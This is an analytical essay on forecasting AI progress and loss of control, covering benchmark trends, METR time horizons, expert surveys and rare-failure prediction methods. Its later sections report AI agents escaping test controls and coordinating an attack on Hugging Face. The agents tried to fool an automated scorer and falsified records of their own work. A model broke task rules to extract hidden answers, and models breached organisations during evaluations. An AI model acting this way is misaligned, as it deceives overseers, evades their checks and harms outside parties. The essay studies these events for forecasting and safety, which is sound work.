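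Many sudden gains in AI capability looked gradual on smoother measures, though later work found some tasks on which models stayed near chance until they passed a threshold. Smoother measures help forecasters who can measure accuracy on each step of a task. They matter less to someone who needs a ten-step task completed, because for that person the system still goes from useless to useful in a short time.

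### Two benchmarks and a steadier index

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best AI system at the time scored 0.5%. The foundation later reported scores of 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

On the log-odds scale, the best score rose by roughly one unit a month both before and after July, although the scores look like a series of jumps. Three results from different systems are too few to establish a trend, but they are as consistent with fast, steady progress as with a break.

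GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the software that passes information between a model and its task. That harness included features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working memory. Anyone who compared the July score with 99.9% would mistake the effect of the different harness for six weeks of progress.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best score rose from about 5% at its launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), but the first score is for the original 50 problems and the second is for a corrected set of 43. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) explains that the correction dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A system cannot reliably score well on problems with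 wrong answer keys, so the old set would probably have shown a smaller rise. Even so, the rise from two or three solved problems to 42 out of 43 is too large for the correction to explain.

Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a similar logistic model to put easy and hard tests on one scale. The best score on the index rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. In a 2026 data insight, Epoch AI put the index's trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The index therefore rose at close to its usual rate while Tier 4 scores went from near zero to almost perfect.

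The index does contain an earlier break. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so a forecaster who relied on the index in early 2024 would have predicted too little progress. The index has been steady since then partly because the logistic model Epoch AI uses to build it removes the sudden rises seen in individual tests.

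### Forecasts that were too low

In the XPT of 2022, participants gave probabilities to levels of AI performance that systems reached by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these figures:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
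| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four results were independent, their joint probability would be about 1 in 500 under the experts' forecasts and 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters', which would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the same advances in language models contributed to all four. If the four results were a single surprise, the ratio would be closer to 2.5 to 1. The superforecasters were clearly too pessimistic about AI, but four related questions are weak evidence about who will be right on other subjects.

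The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks scientists, industry specialists, economists and superforecasters about AI. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between people and half from each person's own uncertainty. The median forecast therefore leaves out much of the disagreement and uncertainty.

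In late 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

The experts' forecasts were too low, but it is uncertain by how much. A reader pointed out that 33% meant solving five problems out of 15. The previous four leading models had each solved one, though between them they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, a system that scores 33% might have a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The experts also had to forecast the best score, and the best of many attempts on a small test tends to include some good luck.

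A second set of forecasts, made in April and May 2026, concerned the 80% time horizon of AI models. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates each software task by how long a skilled person would need for it. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task that it completes 80% of the time. The longest horizon of any model was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

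The experts' forecast was in line with a sensible extrapolation of METR's long-run trend, in which the time horizon doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year, but progress was faster. The experts' longer forecast is harder to explain. At the same rate, the horizon would pass eight hours around September 2027, but the median expert didn't expect this until 2030. The two forecasts are inconsistent unless the experts expected progress to slow markedly.

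### Forecasts for 2025 that missed in both directions

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people for forecasts of the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the outcomes:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
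|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

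These forecasters predicted benchmark scores well a year ahead, and those who expected human-level machines before 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. So accuracy on next year's scores gives little help in choosing between long-range forecasts. When forecasting Cybench scores, some participants had not extrapolated the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous.

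Forecasts that appear to have overestimated AI progress on SWE-bench Verified may have been wrong about the benchmark more than about the technology. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, since earlier analyses had found errors in only 5–10% of the problems. But in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. A system that solved every problem correctly might therefore score only about 84%, unless it had seen the expected solutions in training, as the audit found some models had.

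### AI 2027 and other predictions that ran late

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI systems automate programming early in 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. The scenario was not a consensus estimate. One of its writers explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was close to the lead author's median when they began writing, and that they accepted less likely details so that they could make specific claims.

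Those specific claims made it possible to grade the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's value also rose more slowly than in the scenario, but its annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, above the predicted $18 billion.

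The 65% figure depends on how the group averaged its results. It gave each category of prediction equal weight, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the average. Averaging the individual predictions gives a pace of 75%, and their median is 84%. The result for time horizons depends on which of the group's forecasts is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of its model, but 0.66 times as fast as in the curve it had published, which contained an error.

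At 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group pushed this back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. Some later results have been faster. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualized revenue in 2026. In August 2026, Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

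Other forecasters also put the main milestones later than AI 2027 did. In late July 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The expert panel's median for general AI was 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming it arrives before 2100. Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from differing definitions of general AI, so answers to different questions can be mistaken for a change of mind.

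Individuals have made bolder mistakes. Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false. Another commentator gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, but none did. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' study gave the same chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

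Forecasts can also go wrong when people treat benchmark results as a measure of ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research staff. AI systems succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks that were about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after an adjustment for unclear or impossible requests, and nine minutes long at Google. The task lengths estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

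Part of this gap arises because METR times people with general programming skill, while a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for this would still leave a threefold or fourfold difference. Naam also finds that the horizon for real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. If that continues, the gap will widen, and a correct forecast of benchmark scores will become less useful for predicting how much work AI systems can take over.

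### Extrapolating a time horizon for one year

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In January 2026 the longest was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released the previous November. If the horizon doubles every d days, then after t days it will be

320 minutes × 2^(t/d)

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, depending on how far back the data go:

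| Data used | Doubling time | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours |

A forecaster who uses the top row treats the recent acceleration as noise around one long trend, while one who uses the bottom row assumes that the trend broke and the rate since 2024 will last. Either will be overconfident if they report only the error in the latest measurement.

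Expressing everything in doublings makes it easier to include the other uncertainty. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. That is a range of 2.1 doublings, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.54. Over a year the rows of the table amount to 1.86, 2.79 and 4.12 doublings. With equal weights, the standard deviation between them is about 0.93. If the two errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is

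√(0.54² + 0.93²) ≈ 1.1 doublings

| Uncertainty included | 90% range after one year |
|---|---|
| Latest measurement only, with the 131-day trend | 20 to 68 hours |
| Latest measurement and choice of trend | 12 to 140 hours |

Even the wider range is probably too narrow. The errors are not fully independent, because METR also used the Claude Opus 4.5 result to fit the trends. If that result was too high, the fitted trends are probably too steep.

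The calculation also leaves out the possibility of a new break in the trend. Under the wider forecast, the chance of a horizon above 200 hours is about 2%. If the forecaster adds a 10% chance that the doubling time halves from 89 days to about 44, that chance rises to about 11%, and nearly all of it comes from the new assumption.

Growth in AI capability could plausibly break from its trend in either direction. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* attributes growth since 2024 to a rapid increase in spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Growth should slow once this training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets, but AI systems that help with AI research could speed it up.

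### Why newer measurements do not settle the trend

When the longest time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra of METR made a forecast for the end of 2026. About a month later, after METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

That estimate seems to support the fastest trend, but its 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Anthropic released the model about ten weeks after Claude Opus 4.5. Over that period, the doubling times in METR's table imply horizons of roughly 7, 8 and 9 hours, all within that interval. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artifact.

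The uncertainty comes from a shortage of hard tasks. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, and the model's horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50% (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). If a model solves most of the longest tasks, it has few failures from which to locate that point, so small changes in the data can move it a long way. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026, but only five of the 228 tasks were that long. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the lengths of the rest.

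In June METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often broke the rules of its tasks, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answer. METR (2026) found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. Estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. All three extrapolations for that month, from about 11 to 28 hours, fall within that range.

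Adding more and harder tasks helps, but it also changes what METR is measuring. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models were largely the same. In March it corrected a modelling choice that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20%. If a trend fitted to a newer set of tasks differs from the January trend, the cause could be a change in AI progress or the change in tasks.

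METR published its next major update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used evaluations relevant to AI research. They say in the paper's full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

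These results partly answer METR's critics. Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, for example, objects that the original tasks were unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. Computers could mark the original tasks, and few of them penalized mistakes or required careful use of limited resources. The new results suggest that there is no single horizon to extrapolate. A forecaster has to decide whether the question concerns work that a computer can check or work that depends on judgment.

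### A possible break inside Anthropic

The best evidence of a recent break in the trend comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR had access to internal data and staff for eleven weeks. It found that Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). After allowing for other uncertainties, METR thought that progress on well-defined tasks had become about twice as fast, though the true factor could be from 1.3 to 3.

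METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it called this number very uncertain. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. METR thought hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. In the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered strongest, so outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning.

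The result depends partly on three models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview, with no change in the rate of progress before or after. Over a short period, a step and a faster rate can look identical. Suppose an index normally rises by 14 points a year:

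| | After 6 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 7 points, then the old rate | 14 points | 28 points |
| Double the old rate | 14 points | 42 points |

The unreleased models extend the faster rise, which makes a single step less likely. But Anthropic's progress is not the same as progress at the frontier. Naam notes that Anthropic accelerated partly because it was catching up with competitors, and he cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which tracks the best model from any company, shows no comparable doubling in its rate through September.

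Forecasters disagreed about whether the finding was a surprise. Zvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The AI Futures Project had predicted that AI would make AI research 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year. If AI accounted for 80% of Anthropic's extra speed, the comparable figure in October was about 1.7. The group's prediction, which it had marked as behind schedule in early 2026, would then be close to on time.

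METR saw no evidence of a major shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following twelve months. But it said it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of these obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

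## Forecasting loss of control over AI systems

AI agents exceeded their authorised limits several times in 2026, but humanity has not permanently lost control of AI. Two groups of forecasters studied the long-run danger together. One group put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%. The 2026 incidents are good evidence that similar ones will follow, but weaker evidence about which group is closer to the truth.

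### Three events that forecasts often blur

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. People use the term for at least three events:

| Event | Example of a forecasting question | Known cases by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An agent exceeds its authorised scope | Will an AI agent break into a system it had no permission to enter this year? | Several |
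| People cannot quickly contain an incident | Will an agent's unauthorised activity go unstopped for more than a day? | At least one arguable case |
| Humans permanently lose control | Will AI systems hold power by 2100 that people cannot take back? | None |

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped its controls and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covers the investigations that followed. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) explains that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had been communicating, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Most of the attackers were trying to learn how an automated scorer judged their work so that they could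 fool it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately.

These agents clearly exceeded their scope, but whether people contained them quickly depends on the definition of "quickly". According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack of 11–13 July, which Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July. A forecasting question would count this case as a failure to contain the agents quickly if it set the limit at a day, but not if it allowed a month.

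Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs.

Only the British figure includes the number of attempts. It gives a rate of 8% (95% interval roughly 4% to 15%) for agents under those test conditions. For the other incidents, the public knows of some failures but not how many comparable runs passed without one. METR wants independent investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, which would help supply the missing number of runs. Even then, the 700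 agents that attacked Hugging Face should count as one incident, because they acted together.

### What the estimates of catastrophe cover

The XPT's medians for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller follow-up with 22 people, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It asked them, "Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100?" Either of these would count:

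1. Humanity goes extinct.
2. Civilisation collapses so badly that, for at least a million years, either the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population stays below one million. The collapse has to begin before 2100.

Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism community suggested the 11 specialists who made up the "concerned" group. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20% over eight weeks, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so neither figure measures what experts in general believe.

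The question also doesn't quite describe loss of control. It wouldn't count AI systems ruling eight billion healthy people forever as an existential catastrophe, but it would count a person deliberately using an obedient AI system to kill everyone. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general.

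Another of the study's questions comes closer to measuring loss of control. It asked when AI would have displaced humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. But this displacement would not necessarily be bad, and the same reader asked whether it would include people choosing to follow the advice of AI systems that served their interests.

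The groups were much closer on a broader set of harms over the next thousand years. These included extinction, misaligned AI halving the population, and AI causing very low human well-being. The concerned group gave them a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. So the sceptics also saw danger from advanced AI, but mostly after 2100.

### What the two groups disagreed about

The groups largely agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond that level, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

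The concerned group pointed to instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different goals will tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave such theories little weight without real examples. They also started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived.

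The two groups also built their estimates differently. Sceptics listed the things that would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Some in the concerned group listed the things that would all have to go right for it to survive. With invented numbers, five steps to disaster with a 25% chance each give

0.25^5 ≈ 0.1%

while five requirements for survival with a 95% chance each give a chance of disaster of

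1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

These results are close to the two groups' medians, although nobody in the example holds an extreme view about any single step. If the items on each list tend to happen together, as they probably do, the chance that all of them happen is higher than the product of their separate probabilities. Accounting for this raises the 0.1%. It also raises the chance of survival in the second calculation, which lowers the 23%, so the two estimates should move closer together.

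Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between the two groups' estimates. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments, which was that policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

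### Events that would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their estimates of catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues give median answers for each group:

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event, sceptics / concerned | Sceptics' estimate of catastrophe if it happens / if not | Concerned group's estimate if it happens / if not |
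|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that leading AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild" | 1% / 25% | 1% / 0.1% | 25% / 23% |
| The median XPT superforecaster gives AI-caused extinction at least a 5% chance | 5% / 30% | 1% / 0.02% | 28% / 17% |
| At least three of five named researchers in AI alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) halve their estimates of catastrophe | 3% / 20% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 6% / 32% |
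| Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 2% / 11.5% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 40% / 19% |
| Developers try to disable an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it shows power-seeking behaviour | 5% / 30% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 30% / 18% |

Each group would give great weight to its own kind of expert. If alignment researchers changed their minds, this would strongly influence the concerned group but would not affect the median sceptic's view. Participants probably meant that such a change would signal important new evidence, not that they would simply copy the experts.

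METR's finding would multiply the sceptics' estimate by ten but still leave a gap of 24 percentage points, so even one of the best cruxes was expected to close only about 5% of the disagreement. Several popular topics were worse cruxes. US economic growth above 4% a year, a law requiring tests before release, or four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence would give the median participant in either group no information about the risk.

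A coherent sceptic cannot expect to change their mind much. Let q be the chance that someone who now says 0.1% will later say 1% or more. Today's forecast must equal the average of the forecasts they expect to make later, so

q × 1% ≤ 0.1%, and therefore q ≤ 10%

If far more than a tenth of the sceptics moved above 1%, that would suggest their original estimates had been too low, unless a single surprising event had moved them all.

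There is little evidence that people can predict their own updates. One question described two separate events in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. The concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe after such events was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour. The second figure was lower than their estimate if the events did not happen. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Participants may also have pictured different events. Someone who thinks AI is safe may imagine a harmless incident that only technically meets the wording, while someone more worried may imagine a system resisting a government.

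### Forecasts made before the 2026 incidents

Few forecasts made before the Hugging Face attack covered incidents like it. The closest are these 2023 answers, and the attack does not clearly settle any of them. METR's investigation did not establish that the agents could survive on their own outside OpenAI and evade deactivation.

The question about disabling an expensive system is a closer match. OpenAI moved to contain its agents, but stopping them is not the same as disabling the underlying model, and fooling a scorer may not count as seeking power. A strict judge would probably say the event had not yet happened, while a lenient one would say it had. The lenient ruling would favour the concerned group's short-term forecast of 30% over the sceptics' 5% by six to one.

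Even under the lenient reading, the disagreement about catastrophe would widen. In 2023, the concerned group predicted that they would move to 30%, and the sceptics predicted that they would move only to 0.2%. The obvious next step is to ask the same 22 people for new estimates and compare them with those predictions.

### How much one incident should change a forecast

Let E be an incident and L a permanent loss of control. Bayes' rule gives

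P(L|E) = P(L) × P(E|L) / P(E)

The incident raises the estimate of L only to the extent that it was more likely in a world heading for permanent loss than it was overall. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that current agents often exceed their scope. If they do, the chance of a serious incident in any year is 60%, and otherwise it is 10%. The overall chance is

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%

After one incident, the probability that agents often exceed their scope is 0.12/0.20, or 60%. The chance of a similar incident the next year becomes

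0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40%

Permanent loss of control would require much more to go wrong. Agents would have to keep operating despite attempts to stop them, gain enough power to matter, and defeat every later response. Suppose the probability of permanent loss is 1% if current agents often exceed their scope and 0.5% if they don't. The forecaster's estimate of permanent loss then rises only from 0.6% to 0.8%, while the estimate for similar incidents doubles. More incidents of the same kind could not raise the estimate of permanent loss above 1%. Raising it further would take evidence about the later steps, such as agents that people repeatedly fail to shut down.

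The result depends on how closely today's behaviour is linked to the final outcome. If permanent loss has a 10% chance when current agents often exceed their scope, and still 0.5% otherwise, the answer changes:

| Estimate | Before the incident | After the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Similar incident in the next year | 20% | 40% |
| Permanent loss, weak link | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Permanent loss, strong link | 2.4% | 6.2% |

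With the strong link, the estimate for a similar incident still rises by more percentage points, but the estimate for permanent loss of control rises by a larger factor.

Cotra argues for something like the strong link. At Hugging Face, over a thousand agents cooperated on long projects, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case was a single agent cheating on a test. Cotra feels that, compared with the earlier cases, the Hugging Face case was "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. She expects that within six months agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden presence inside such a company. Later, more capable models could then protect and extend that presence while the company and governments came to depend on them. She is unsure there will be another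 warning this clear.

Cotra is right that large-scale cooperation and falsified records are stronger evidence than one more agent cheating on a test. But being halfway from cheating to takeover in scale and deceptiveness does not make takeover 50% likely, and the remaining half may be much harder. The agents made little effort to hide from people, although Cotra thinks they easily could have. One reader asked why OpenAI had not run the tests on machines without an internet connection. If simple precautions like that would have prevented the attack, it was partly evidence of poor security, which companies can improve.

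### Failures too rare to appear in tests

Developers would prefer to forecast dangerous behaviour before release. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of a particular failure each time someone uses it. Over ten million independent uses, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 99.995%

If a system's true failure rate is one in a million, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has a 99% chance of seeing no failures. By the rule of three, 10,000 tests without a failure exclude only rates above about 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the true rate. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

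In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. A prompt may have a 1-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer even if the model refuses on the first try. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, p. Researchers can estimate it by repeating the prompt many times, or calculate the chance of a specific answer from the model's word probabilities.

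The forecast then uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample:

1. Measure p for every test prompt.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the line ln S = a × score + b, where S is the share of prompts that score higher.
4. To forecast the most dangerous of n prompts after release, set S to 1/n. The line gives a score of −(ln n + b)/a.
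5. Convert that score back into a probability.

The straight line assumes that the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of three shapes that the extremes of many distributions approach. Here is an invented example based on 1,000 test prompts:

| Number of prompts | Forecast p for the most dangerous prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
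| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |

The values for 100 and 1,000 prompts come from the test, and the rest come from extending the line. Each tenfold increase in prompts reduces −ln p by a third. The model would almost certainly never fail during the test, but the forecast is that one of a million prompts will make it fail about once in 15 tries.

The same line can give the share of prompts above a chosen danger level, or the chance that at least one of n prompts leads to a failure. The second calculation multiplies together each prompt's chance of passing safely, so it is valid only if failures are independent. It does not cover failures that spread between agents, as when the agents at Hugging Face recruited one another.

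### How well the forecasts worked

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models, mostly with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk from the most dangerous prompt in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

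Some forecasts were far off, though. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000.

They also forecast how often models would pick multiple-choice answers that involved seeking power, preserving themselves or copying themselves elsewhere. The average error for the worst case was 5 percentage points, but it was 14 points when the misaligned answer had at most a 50% chance on every test prompt, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it does as an agent with real tools.

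The largest deployment in these experiments was only a thousand times the size of the test. Models in public use receive billions of requests, so a real forecast would have to extrapolate much further. The method also assumes that prompts after release resemble the test prompts, but attackers change their prompts in response to a model's defences, and users try new things as models improve.

A developer can make tests more realistic by replaying past conversations with a new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) finds that a company's private records predict behaviour after release much better than a public collection of chats does, which puts outside auditors at a disadvantage. But replaying can find only failures that the old conversations provoke. If a new model has tools that its predecessors lacked, old records may contain nothing that would lead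 it to misuse those tools. Similarly, tests of isolated agents would not have contained the messages that the agents at Hugging Face sent each other.

### Training models to fail more predictably

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the chance that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tested, the forecast underestimated this chance on the most dangerous prompts.

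One cause of such errors is a rare kind of prompt that the test doesn't include. If one prompt in 10,000 is of an especially dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, while a million prompts after release will contain about 100. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, and if those carry no information about the dangerous kind, a better formula cannot help. The tail of the scores can also curve, which makes the forecast too high or too low depending on the direction.

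Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the formula. They repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, use the test set to forecast the worst results in the deployment set, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. Because a model could become more predictable by failing more often, they apply a correction to a task only if it would lower the risk on that task.

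In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error on new tasks by a factor of about 60, which makes the typical error about eight times smaller. Training the model only to be safer cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In a small simulated world where an agent had to avoid traps, the forecast training cut it by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for better performance. For the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the forecast training cut one small model's squared error by a median factor of 3.3, which leaves the typical error at a little more than half its previous size.

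This is promising, because a predictable model is easier to judge before release. But a password game and a simple maze are very different from hundreds of agents with internet access. The large training set must also include examples of the dangerous kind of task, so the training can't guarantee a good forecast for a danger that nobody thought to include.

### Risk models built from expert estimates

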